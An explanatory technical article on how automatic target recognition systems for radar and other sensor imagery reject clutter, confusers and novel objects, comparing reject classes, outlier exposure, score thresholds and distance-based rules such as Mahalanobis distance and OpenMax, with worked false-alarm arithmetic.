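# Can one "not a target" class cover open-ended clutter and novelty in automatic target recognition?

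## What a target recognizer must reject

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to known target types, usually military vehicles, aircraft or ships. The data may come from a video or infrared camera, a laser scanner, or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from radar echoes gathered along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. Some ATR systems act alone. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011), a US Army Research Laboratory survey, gives the example of a missile seeker in its last phase of flight. In aided recognition, the software marks up an image and a person makes the final decision.

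Almost everything in a target recognizer's view is something other than a target. Its developers train it to name a finite list of target types, called its target library. It must reject everything else, including terrain, buildings, wreckage, civilian traffic and any military equipment missing from the list. One way to do that is to add an output called a reject class and train it on examples of non-targets. Whether a single reject class can cover everything its training examples left out depends partly on what the recognizer must reject and how often.

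### The processing chain

Most ATR systems reject non-targets in stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical three-stage design for radar images to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, in 1993. One algorithm could in principle do the whole job, but *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka) gives two reasons the laboratory split it up. High-resolution radar images are hard to model accurately, and an early stage that needs little computation can remove most of the pixels before the more demanding stages run.

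The prescreener comes first and looks for bright spots. It compares each pixel with a ring of its neighbors and keeps the pixel if

$$\frac{X_t - \hat\mu_c}{\hat\sigma_c} > K,$$

where $X_t$ is the pixel's amplitude, $\hat\mu_c$ and $\hat\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the amplitudes in the ring, and $K$ is a constant that the designer sets. The ring stands some way off from the pixel, so that a target's own bright parts do not inflate the background estimate. The software then groups neighboring hits and cuts out a patch around each group. These patches are the candidates. Open fields, water and most woodland drop out here, because nothing in them stands out enough from its surroundings.

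The discriminator examines each candidate at finer resolution to remove natural clutter that the prescreener let through. The Lincoln version measured how much the brightness varied, how tightly the brightest points clustered, and what share of the total power the brightest 5% of points carried. A vehicle returns much of its power from a few strong reflectors, while a tree spreads it out. The discriminator rejected a candidate if its measurements were too far from those of the training targets. Most buildings and bridges pass this stage, so the classifier has to reject man-made objects. Lincoln's classifier compared each remaining candidate with stored reference images of a tank, an armored personnel carrier and a howitzer, 72 views of each. It labeled the candidate as clutter if no comparison reached a minimum score.

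In *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) ran this chain on images of 5 square kilometers of ground, 177 vehicles in the open and 162 vehicles under radar camouflage. The prescreener left about 30 false alarms per square kilometer, the discriminator cut that to 3, and the classifier cut it to 0.3. Every vehicle in the open survived all three stages, but this is weak evidence because the designers had trained the system on those vehicles and set its thresholds to keep them. The camouflaged vehicles were the real test. Each stage discarded some of them, leaving 82% after the prescreener, 75% after the discriminator and 70% after the classifier.

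The classifier labeled 14% of the clutter that reached it as armored personnel carriers. That is roughly two objects out of only about fifteen, given three false alarms per square kilometer over 5 square kilometers.

Zhou and colleagues note that "detection" once often meant the prescreener alone and now tends to include the discriminator as well. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a chain with only two parts, an anomaly detector followed by a classifier that finishes rejecting clutter. Under any of these descriptions, the non-targets that reach the classifier are the ones that earlier stages could not tell from targets. They are much harder to reject than random pieces of landscape, and a reject class at this point in the chain has to handle them.

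### Clutter, confusers and novel objects

Clutter is natural or man-made background that produces target-like responses in a sensor. The textbook chapter's examples include a hot patch of ground and an opening between two trees, so clutter need not be a solid object. Man-made ("cultural") clutter is usually harder to reject. The most difficult of the three clutter sets Kreithen and colleagues used came from the town of Concord, Massachusetts, and included a church, a house and an overhead telephone wire.

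A confuser is a specific non-target object that resembles a target, such as a vehicle outside the library. In *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models*, Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017) built recognizers for the Lockheed C-130 transport at Sandia National Laboratories. Their confusers included the Lockheed P-3 and the Ilyushin Il-38, which have four turboprop engines like the C-130. They then trained recognizers with the P-3 as the target. Whether a similar-looking object is a target or a confuser therefore depends only on whether it is in the library.

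According to the textbook chapter, each test's designers decide whether reporting a military truck that is not on the recognizer's target list counts as a correct detection or a false alarm. They may also put such objects in a "don't care" category that does not affect the score. Two false-alarm figures are therefore comparable only if the testers treated off-list vehicles in the same way.

Novelty is a different matter again. An object is novel if the training data contained nothing of its kind, whether it is clutter or a confuser. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, a paper on image classifiers in general, set the distinction out formally. They begin with the set $\mathcal{C}$ of known classes that the network should name. Everything else is unknown, and they divide it in two:

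- $\mathcal{B}$, the kinds of non-target that appear in training. The literature often calls them "known unknowns"; the plainer term is seen negatives.
- $\mathcal{A}$, the kinds that turn up only in testing or in use. The usual name is "unknown unknowns", or here, unseen non-targets.

Since the kinds of non-target have no natural end, $\mathcal{B}$ can only ever be a small part of the whole.

If a developer trains a reject class on trees, barns and pickup trucks, a new photograph of another pickup is a seen negative because the training data included pickups. A bridge is unseen clutter, and an armored bulldozer is an unseen confuser. A test using only new pictures of trees, barns and pickups would measure how well the recognizer handles new images of those kinds of object, but not how well it rejects bridges or bulldozers.

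Real targets can also look unfamiliar. The camouflaged vehicles in the Lincoln test were library types whose appearance differed from the training images, and the chain lost 30% of them. A recognizer that rejected everything unfamiliar would lose more.

### Why an ordinary classifier always names a known type

A standard neural-network classifier has no way to decline. For each input it computes one raw number per library type, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

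$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}.$$

Here $l_c(x)$ is the logit for type $c$ given input $x$, and the sum runs over the types in the library. The probabilities add up to one for any input, and the output is the type with the highest probability. If the library holds a tank, a personnel carrier and a howitzer, the recognizer must label a barn as one of the three.

The winning probability is not necessarily low either, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 8, 3 and 2 give the leading type a probability of 99%, and logits of 1, −4 and −5 give it the same probability, although the network's response to that type is far weaker. Dhamija and colleagues trace the observation that softmax can inflate a weak response back to 1990 work on handwriting recognition.

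Bapst and colleagues describe a simple classifier that separates two types of object with a flat boundary. The boundary divides the space of possible inputs into two unbounded regions, though the training examples of each type may fill only a small part of their region. An object of neither type is still assigned to one of them, even if it is far from every training example. More training data for the two types moves the boundary but leaves both regions unbounded. To reject such objects, a designer must add either an extra class or a rule that rejects inputs with low scores or inputs too far from the known targets.

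### CCR, FPR and AUROC

A recognizer that can refuse to name a type can make two kinds of error, and a single accuracy figure combines them. Dhamija and colleagues measure them separately with two rates, both of which depend on a threshold $\theta$, the lowest score at which the system will name a type.

The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of real targets for which the right type has the highest score and that score exceeds $\theta$. Rejecting a target lowers the CCR, and so does labeling a tank as a howitzer. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-targets that the system assigns to any known type. Raising $\theta$ lowers both rates. At the lowest threshold, the system rejects nothing, so the CCR equals ordinary classification accuracy. "CCR at 1% FPR" is the share of targets correctly classified when $\theta$ is set so that 1% of non-targets are accepted.

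AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% means chance. It is the most common main metric in research on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't measure whether targets are identified correctly, and it averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use in the field.

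Two hypothetical recognizers show that the same AUROC can go with very different CCRs at a low FPR. In recognizer A, 95% of non-targets score below every target and the other 5% score above every target. In recognizer B, 90% of targets score above every non-target, and the other 10% are scattered evenly among the non-targets. Both have an AUROC of 95%. At the threshold for 1% FPR, recognizer A rejects every target, so its CCR is zero. Recognizer B keeps about 90% of its targets, so its CCR is about 90% if it classifies them correctly.

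Real systems can behave somewhat like recognizer A. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, tested it with Devanagari characters as non-targets, and rejected inputs with low softmax scores. The CCR was 90% at 10% FPR, but fell to 8% at 1% FPR and to zero at 0.1%. Some of the Devanagari characters scored higher than nearly all the digits.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found a similar gap with ODIN, a scoring method for image classifiers. Their network was trained to recognize ten kinds of everyday object, and the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 89.9%, but a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of the familiar images let through 51% of the house numbers. The same network at the same threshold let through only 11% of a set of unfamiliar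 scene photographs. An FPR therefore depends on the collection of non-targets as well as the recognizer, and changing the collection can multiply it several times over.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Low false positive rates matter so much in ATR because targets are rare. Take 20,000 candidate objects, of which 10 are targets and 19,990 are not. At 90% CCR the system names 9 targets correctly. At 1% FPR it also names about 200 non-targets as targets. Of its 209 declarations, 9 are right, which is about 4%. In general, with $T$ targets and $N$ non-targets,

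$$\text{share of declarations that are right} = \frac{\text{CCR}\cdot T}{\text{CCR}\cdot T + \text{FPR}\cdot N}.$$

The formula leaves out any real target that is given the wrong name, though here such errors could add at most one more wrong declaration. In the table, CCR stays at 90% and only the FPR varies.

| FPR | Targets named correctly, of 10 | False declarations | Share of declarations that are right |
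|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1,999 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 2 | 82% |

Recognizing the targets more accurately hardly helps. Even a perfect CCR at 1% FPR would give only 10 correct declarations among 210, or just under 5%. For half the declarations to be correct at 90% CCR, the FPR has to fall to about 0.045%, or one non-target in 2,200. The table is also optimistic, because tightening a threshold normally lowers CCR somewhat. At 1% FPR, a recognizer with the digit network's curve would find fewer than one of the ten targets and still make 200 false declarations.

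*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, points out that AUROC does not depend on how common positive cases are, while measures based on precision, the share of positive calls that are right, do. A recognizer would therefore have the same AUROC with 10 targets among 20 objects as with 10 among 20,000.

The figures in the example are plausible. At the Lincoln prescreener's rate of 30 false alarms per square kilometer, 20,000 candidates correspond to about 670 square kilometers, a square 26 kilometers on a side. The discriminator and classifier together cut that rate to 0.3 per square kilometer, or 1% of the original. Over the whole area, the 1993 system would have raised about 200 false alarms, assuming that all the ground resembled the 5 square kilometers of the test.

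Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. According to the textbook chapter, confirming 0.001 false alarms per square kilometer is infeasible because it would mean checking the true contents of an area nearly the size of Connecticut. Image benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. In one experiment, Dhamija and colleagues had 4,500 unseen images and gave no CCR at an FPR of 0.01%, which would be less than half an image.

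The harm a false declaration does depends on who or what acts on it. When a person reviews declarations, the first harm is lost time. Ratches reports that operators spend too long examining false alarms and that, in ground combat, there can be so many that the operator switches the system off. Firing at a false target also gives away the vehicle's position and invites return fire. A weapon that selects its own target has no operator to discard false declarations, and some of the objects it might misidentify are civilian. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) warns that autonomous systems may not always perform in use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. He uses "known unknowns" for these failures, which is not the term's meaning in machine learning,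 and argues that they bear directly on how the laws of war apply to such weapons.

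## Three rules for rejecting an object: reject class, score threshold and distance

Targets are so rare among the candidates that a recognizer's usefulness depends heavily on how it rejects objects. It can use a reject class, a threshold on the best score, or a limit on the distance from the known targets. Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 chain already used a distance rule in its discriminator and a score threshold in its classifier.

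The body of a neural network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$, called features. The last layer computes each type's logit as a weighted sum of the features, $l_c(x) = w_c \cdot \varphi(x)$, sometimes plus a constant. A reject class adds an output to the last layer, a threshold rule uses only the logits or the probabilities, and a distance rule usually uses the features.

The choice of rule affects upkeep as well as accuracy. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that a developer can attach a separate rejector to a finished classifier but must train a built-in rejector together with the classifier. A developer can therefore add a threshold or distance rule to a recognizer already in service. A reject class requires retraining, both to add it and to cover each new kind of negative.

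### The reject class

A library of $K$ target types becomes a network with $K+1$ outputs. Softmax runs over all of them, so the reject output competes with the target types for the same total probability:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'=1}^{K+1} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}.$$

If a library has two types and an object has logits of 4 for tank and 1 for truck, the probability of tank is 0.95 without a reject class. A reject logit of 2 lowers it to 0.84. A reject logit of 5 lowers it to 0.27, and rejection becomes the most probable output at 0.72.

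The network learns the reject logit as it learns the others, by minimizing a loss over labeled images:

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_{c_n} \log p_{c_n}(x_n).$$

Here $c_n$ is the correct output for image $n$, either a target type or the reject class, and $w_{c_n}$ is the weight for that class. The loss is large when the correct output has a low probability. Weights matter because non-targets usually outnumber targets. With 1,000 tanks, 1,000 trucks and 18,000 non-targets, a network that rejected everything would be right on 90% of the training images. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) uses $w_c = N/\big((K+1)N_c\big)$, where $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$. In this example, each target image gets a weight of 6.67 and each non-target 0.37, so every class has the same total weight.

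Balanced weights have a side effect that is easy to miss. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideally trained reject output computes:

$$p_{K+1}(x) = \frac{p(x\mid o)\,p(o)}{p(x\mid o)\,p(o) + p(x\mid i)\,p(i)}.$$

In this formula, $p(x\mid o)$ is how common an image like $x$ is among the training non-targets, $p(x\mid i)$ is how common it is among the targets, and $p(o)$ and $p(i)$ are the shares of non-targets and targets. The balanced weights in the example make the network behave as if a third of all objects were non-targets, but in the previous section's example 1,999 of 2,000 candidates were. To correct for this, the designer would have to multiply the odds of rejection by about 4,000, which means adding 8.3 to the reject logit. The object with a 0.84 probability of being a tank would then have a probability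 of about 0.002. This figure assumes that non-targets in the field resemble those in training.

The simplest way to use a reject class is to reject the object when the reject output is the largest, which requires no threshold. This can give odd results when two target types look alike. With logits of 4 for tank, 4 for truck and 4.1 for reject, the recognizer rejects the object even though tank and truck together have a probability of 64%.

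The alternative is to compute a score and set a cut-off on it. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare two scores. One is $s_1 = 1 - p_{K+1}(x)$, the probability that the object is a target of any type. The other is $s_2$, the highest probability of any single target type, which in the ideal case is

$$s_2(x) = p(i\mid x)\,\max_c\, p(c\mid x, i),$$

the probability that the object is a target, multiplied by the probability of the best type given that it is one. With logits of 4, 4 and 2, $s_1$ is 0.94 and $s_2$ is 0.47. A cut-off of 0.8 on $s_1$ would keep this object, and the recognizer would have to guess between tank and truck. The same cut-off on $s_2$ would refuse it. For a situation in which the likely non-targets are unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$, because it depends less on the choice of training negatives. An unfamiliar object scores high only if the reject output is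 low and one target type clearly beats the others.

A reject class must place non-targets as different as trees, church roofs and howitzers of a type outside the library in a single convex region of feature space. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so the region where one output is highest contains the straight line between any two points in it. Dhamija and colleagues criticize the single-region requirement because it applies however closely a non-target resembles a known type. A howitzer outside the library shares most of its visible features with one inside it, yet the network has to find features that place the two far apart.

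The rule also assumes that if the reject probability is close to 1 on the training negatives, it will exceed the probability of each target type for every unseen non-target. Dhamija and colleagues state this assumption formally, but the loss does not guarantee it. Where training supplied neither targets nor negatives, Bitterwolf's formula is zero divided by zero, and the network's output is an extrapolation. The next section examines whether any collection of negatives could make the assumption safe.

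### Several reject outputs

One way around the single region is to give the network several reject outputs and count only the largest. Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, do this in a method called PROSER. With $B$ reject outputs, each with its own weights $v_b$, the reject logit is

$$l_{K+1}(x) = \max_{1 \le b \le B} v_b \cdot \varphi(x).$$

If the reject outputs for an object are 2, −1 and 0.5, the reject logit is the largest of them, 2. Non-targets can occupy up to $B$ separate regions, so trees and bulldozers don't have to share one.

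PROSER continues training a finished classifier with two additions. The first is an extra loss term for images of real targets. The usual term is low when the correct type has the highest logit. The extra term leaves out the correct type and is low when the reject output has the highest logit among the rest. For a picture of a tank, the network therefore learns to rank tank first, reject second and truck below both. If an object matches no type, all the type logits should fall, leaving the reject logit highest. The reject logit then works as a cut-off that varies from image to image.

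The second addition creates artificial negatives, so the method needs no real non-targets. The software blends the features of images of two different types partway through the network, in random proportions, and trains the network to reject the result. Blending pixels would be riskier, because a mixture of two types can happen to look like a third.

After training, the developers add a constant to the reject logit. They choose the constant so that the network accepts 95% of held-out images of known types and therefore rejects about 5% of real targets.

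The artificial negatives are also the method's weak point. A blend of tank and truck lies between the tanks and the trucks, so it tightens the boundary there. It does little for the far side of the tanks, where a bulldozer or a fuel storage tank might fall. When Bisgin and colleagues rewrote the code, they found that the original didn't check that the two blended images came from different types, so the network sometimes learns to reject a blend of two tanks. They also tried between 1 and 100 reject outputs, and no number was best throughout. For an ordinary classifier, the best number was 100, 1 or 10, depending on which of three sets of known and unknown classes they used.

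### Outlier exposure

A developer can also train on negatives without giving them an output. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the $K$ target outputs and train the network to spread its probability evenly over them whenever it sees a negative. For image classifiers, their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{targets}}\big[-\log S_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{negatives}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log S_c(x)\Big],$$

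where $S_c$ is the ordinary softmax probability, $y$ is the correct type and $\lambda$ sets how much the negatives count. They used $\lambda = 0.5$ for images, a value low enough to leave the accuracy on known classes almost unchanged. Their usual procedure was to take a trained classifier and continue training it with the negatives for ten passes through the data.

The entropic open-set loss of Dhamija and colleagues is nearly the same. It gives each training image one of two losses:

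$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a target of type } c,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{c=1}^{K} \log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a seen negative.}\end{cases}$$

For a negative with logits of 4 for tank and 1 for truck, the loss is 1.55. It is lowest, at 0.69 (ln 2), when both types have a probability of one half. If the last layer adds no constants to the logits, an all-zero feature list gives equal logits and therefore the minimum loss. Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that unfamiliar characters already tended to produce smaller features than digits, and their loss strengthens this tendency. A further version, the Objectosphere loss, pushes the features of negatives toward zero and those of known types above a set size. Negatives then don't need their own region, and a non-target can have the same features as a known type as long as those features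 are weak.

In use, the recognizer names the top type if its probability exceeds a cut-off, so outlier exposure is a way of training a network for a threshold rule. It still depends on the negatives as much as a reject class does. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the ideal network trained this way outputs

$$S_c(x) = p(i\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,i) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(i\mid x)\big),$$

where $p(i\mid x)$ is the same estimate, learned from the same negatives, that a reject class makes. When they trained reject classes and outlier exposure on the same data with the same settings, the two performed similarly.

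The scores have different scales. Suppose an object has an even chance of being a target and, if it is one, a 90% chance of being a tank. In a two-type library, a reject class gives a top target probability of 0.45 and outlier exposure gives 0.70. A cut-off tuned for one would be wrong for the other.

Outlier exposure also discards a distinction that an operator may need. With two types in the library, the network should give 50% to each, both for a tree and for a half-hidden vehicle that could be either type. A reject class separates these cases, since its output should be high for the tree and low for the vehicle.

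The method can fail if the negatives are poorly chosen. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as negatives, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that the method falls short when the normal images are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle, and that training on random natural images did little to help a network detect defects in manufactured parts. Vehicles outside the library that differ from a target only in detail are subtle anomalies.

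### Thresholds on the score

C. K. Chow derived the optimal threshold rule in 1970 for a classifier whose probabilities are correct, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates it for any number of classes. Suppose a wrong name has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of $c$. Naming a type with probability $p$ has an average loss of $1-p$, so the rule refuses if the highest probability is at most $1-c$. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), $c = 0.2$ and the classifier names a class only if its probability exceeds 0.8. With two types, the highest probability is always at least 0.5, so the rule never refuses if $c$ is greater than 0.5.

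Chow's proof assumes that every object belongs to one of the known types. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the same cut-off to detect objects that belong to none. Their score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_c S_c(x)$. Taken literally, it is a poor measure of confidence, since their network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The rule can still work because it only needs familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they tended to, and the method became the standard baseline.

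Rounding can make the ranking fail. Bisgin and colleagues note that many scores round to exactly 1, and then no cut-off can achieve a low false positive rate. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a score rounds to 1 when the top logit exceeds the next by about 17 or more. If 1% of non-targets have such a lead, the designer can't get the false positive rate below 1% without rejecting every target.

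#### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier may need to reject an object because it could be either of two library types, which Hendrickx and colleagues call ambiguity rejection, or because it is unlike anything in the training data, which they call novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises when the types overlap in the available measurements, as with a tank and a truck seen through foliage, and more training images of both won't remove the overlap. An ordinary classifier models only how to tell the types apart, so Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that it supports ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, make the same objection to Chow's rule, which protects against confusing known classes but not against unknown objects, which often receive confident labels.

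Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that the failure can be complete. They show that, for any cut-off on the maximum softmax probability, the rule disagrees with the best possible decision in some cases. In the hypothetical example below, the library holds a tank and a truck, and the only other vehicle in the area is a bulldozer. The first three columns of figures give the true probabilities, and the last gives the top softmax score of a perfect classifier trained only on tanks and trucks.

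| Object | Tank | Truck | Bulldozer | Top softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden vehicle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle in the open | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Softmax leaves out the probability that the object is a bulldozer and rescales the probabilities of the two library types to sum to one. With a cut-off of 0.8, the classifier rejects the half-hidden vehicle, although it is 90% likely to be a target, and labels the probable bulldozer a tank.

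The best possible rule in their analysis uses two quantities. With $c_{\text{in}}$ as the cost of refusing a target and $c_{\text{out}}$ as the cost of accepting a non-target, it refuses $x$ when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Big(1 - \max_c p(c\mid x, i)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p(x\mid o)}{p(x\mid i)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

The first term measures ambiguity and the second measures novelty. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the second term vanishes, leaving Chow's rule. The ratio in the second term compares how common such an object is among non-targets with how common it is among targets. A classifier trained only on targets gives no estimate of this ratio, while one with a reject class estimates it from the negatives in its training data.

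#### Logit and energy scores

Other scores keep some of the information that softmax discards. The maximum logit rule uses $\max_c l_c(x)$ directly. In the previous section, logits of 8, 3 and 2 and logits of 1, −4 and −5 both gave a top probability of 99%. Their maximum logits are 8 and 1, so a cut-off at 4 would separate them. However, the rule ignores ambiguity. An object with logits of 8 and 8 also passes, although the recognizer has no basis for choosing between the two types.

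The energy score combines all the logits. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives it as

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{l_c(x)/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ is a constant, usually 1. High energy marks an unfamiliar object, so the recognizer refuses $x$ when $E(x)$ is above a cut-off. The two sets of logits above have energies of −8.01 and −1.01. As $T$ approaches zero, $-E(x)$ approaches the maximum logit, so the logit rule is a limiting case of the energy rule. At $T = 1$, the two are related to the softmax score by

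$$\log \max_c S_c(x) = \max_c l_c(x) + E(x).$$

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax score subtracts. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar image and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had nearly the same softmax scores (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

An energy cut-off is also equivalent to a reject class with a fixed logit. Dhamija and colleagues describe a 1990 proposal from handwriting recognition that adds a constant $e^{\alpha}$ to the denominator of the softmax function, which is the same as adding a reject output with logit $\alpha$ for every image. The known types together then hold more than half of the probability exactly when $\log\sum_c e^{l_c(x)} > \alpha$, or, at $T=1$, when $E(x) < -\alpha$. A trained reject class replaces the fixed logit with one that the network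 computes for each image.

Logit and energy scores still contain no direct information about non-targets, and Narasimhan and colleagues say the maximum logit can fail for that reason. A cut-off also leaves each type's region unbounded, as in an ordinary classifier. A logit grows without limit as the features move in the direction of its weights, so an object far beyond every training tank in that direction gets a higher tank logit than any real tank. Mahdavi and Carvalho call the danger of labeling such distant objects "open space risk". A higher cut-off moves the near edge of the region but leaves the far side open.

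#### Setting the cut-off

A designer can set the cut-off with held-out images of targets, for instance by choosing the value that accepts 95% of them. This needs no negatives, but it doesn't control the false positive rate, as the results on house numbers and scene photographs in the previous section showed.

The other way is to collect non-targets and choose the cut-off that accepts a stated share of them. That takes a large collection. At the rate of one in 2,200 from the earlier example, a sample of 2,200 non-targets would contain about one accepted object to calibrate against. The result also holds only for non-targets like those in the sample. For example, Zhou, Ye and Zhan trained a classifier on four handwritten digits, which did not include 4 or 5. They set a cut-off that separated the training digits well from the numeral 4, but the same cut-off did not suit the numeral 5.

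### Distance from the known targets

A distance rule measures how typical an object is of the targets in the library, regardless of how much better one type fits than another. It can be trained on targets alone. It estimates only the denominator of the ratio $p(x\mid o)/p(x\mid i)$.

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking images by their true density among the targets gives the same order as an ideal reject class trained against uniform noise. By the same reasoning, a density rule applied to features, which leaves out the numerator, assumes that non-targets are spread uniformly over feature space. Real clutter is concentrated, and some of it may lie close to the targets. Density estimates can also be badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues found that advanced generative models trained on photographs of everyday objects could assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to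 the everyday objects.

#### Mahalanobis distance

The most common formula allows for the fact that some features vary more than others. For type $c$, let $\mu_c$ be the average feature list of its training images, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a type and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$D_c(x) = \sqrt{\big(\varphi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\varphi(x)-\mu_c\big)},$$

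and the recognizer refuses $x$ if the smallest $D_c(x)$ over all types exceeds a cut-off.

If the features vary independently, Mahalanobis distance measures each difference in standard deviations before combining them. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among tanks. An object that differs from the average tank by 4 in the first feature alone is 2 standard deviations away. One that differs by 2 in the second feature alone is 4 standard deviations away. The second object is therefore farther from the average tank by Mahalanobis distance, even though the first is farther by ordinary distance.

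If the features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, designers can calculate the cut-off from theory. With two features, 95% of targets have a squared distance below 5.99. Real features seldom fit that distribution well, so designers usually set the cut-off using held-out targets.

Estimating the covariance matrix takes many images. Lincoln's classifier stored 72 views of each of three vehicles, or 216 images. Once each vehicle's average is subtracted, these images can support an invertible covariance matrix for at most 213 features, but modern networks often have around 2,000. A designer with so little data must use fewer features or assume a simpler matrix, such as one with no correlations between features.

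#### Nearest neighbors

An average can be a bad summary of a type. If a tank's front and side views form two separate clusters of features, their average falls in the gap between them, where no tank has ever appeared. An object at that average would have a distance of zero.

A nearest-neighbor rule avoids this by comparing the object with individual training images. It finds the $k$-th closest training target in feature space and rejects the object if that distance exceeds a cut-off. With $k = 1$, a single mislabeled training image can make the recognizer accept any object close to it in feature space, and a larger $k$ guards against that. However, the system must store the features of its training targets and search them for each candidate.

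Whichever method the designer chooses, the score must keep rising for objects beyond the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that some outlier detectors never give a new object a higher score than the most unusual training example. A cut-off for such a detector either rejects nothing or rejects some of the training targets.

#### OpenMax

Types differ in how widely their images scatter, so one distance cut-off rarely suits them all. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) addresses this with OpenMax, which replaces the softmax function in a trained classifier. OpenMax estimates how far each type's images extend and converts distance into a reject logit.

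They measure distance between whole lists of logits, which they call activation vectors. A picture of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks and for whales as well, so the full list is a kind of fingerprint for the class. For each class, OpenMax averages the lists of the training images that the network classified correctly, and then computes each image's distance from that average. It keeps only the largest distances, 20 per class in their experiments, because these mark the edge of the class. It fits a Weibull distribution to them, one of the three families that extreme value theory gives for the largest values in a sample. The fitted curve gives the probability that a distance $d$ is beyond the edge of class $c$:

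$$W_c(d) = 1 - \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_c}{\lambda_c}\right)^{\kappa_c}\right] \quad \text{for } d > \tau_c,$$

and zero for smaller distances. The fit sets the shift $\tau_c$, the scale $\lambda_c$ and the shape $\kappa_c$.

For a new image, OpenMax revises the $\alpha$ highest logits, 10 in their experiments. The logit ranked $i$-th becomes

$$\hat l_c = l_c\,\big(1 - r_i\,W_c(d_c)\big), \qquad r_i = \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha},$$

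and the amounts removed add up to the logit of a new reject output, which joins the softmax calculation. (The algorithm as printed has $1 - W_c$ where $W_c$ stands here, which would penalize images close to the average. The paper's text describes the version given here.)

Suppose a ten-type recognizer gives logits of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for everything else. Ordinary softmax gives tank a probability of 0.84. If the object is far from the average tank, with $W = 0.8$, and $W = 0.5$ for truck, OpenMax lowers the tank logit to 1.12 and the truck logit to 0.6. The reject logit is the sum of the two reductions, 3.28, which gives the reject output a probability of 0.67 and tank 0.08. OpenMax refuses an object if the reject output wins or if the winning type's probability is below a further cut-off, so it combines a distance rule, a reject output and a threshold rule.

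OpenMax fits its curves without negatives, but Bendale and Boult tuned the tail size, the number of revised logits and the final cut-off on training images plus a sample of images from other classes. Raising the tail size above 20 made OpenMax reject more unfamiliar images, but also more correctly classified ones. Bisgin and colleagues later found that the best settings depended on the classes and the training method. Distance rules are commonly tuned on negatives before testing, even when they need none in principle. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector in their comparison on photographs from outside the known classes.

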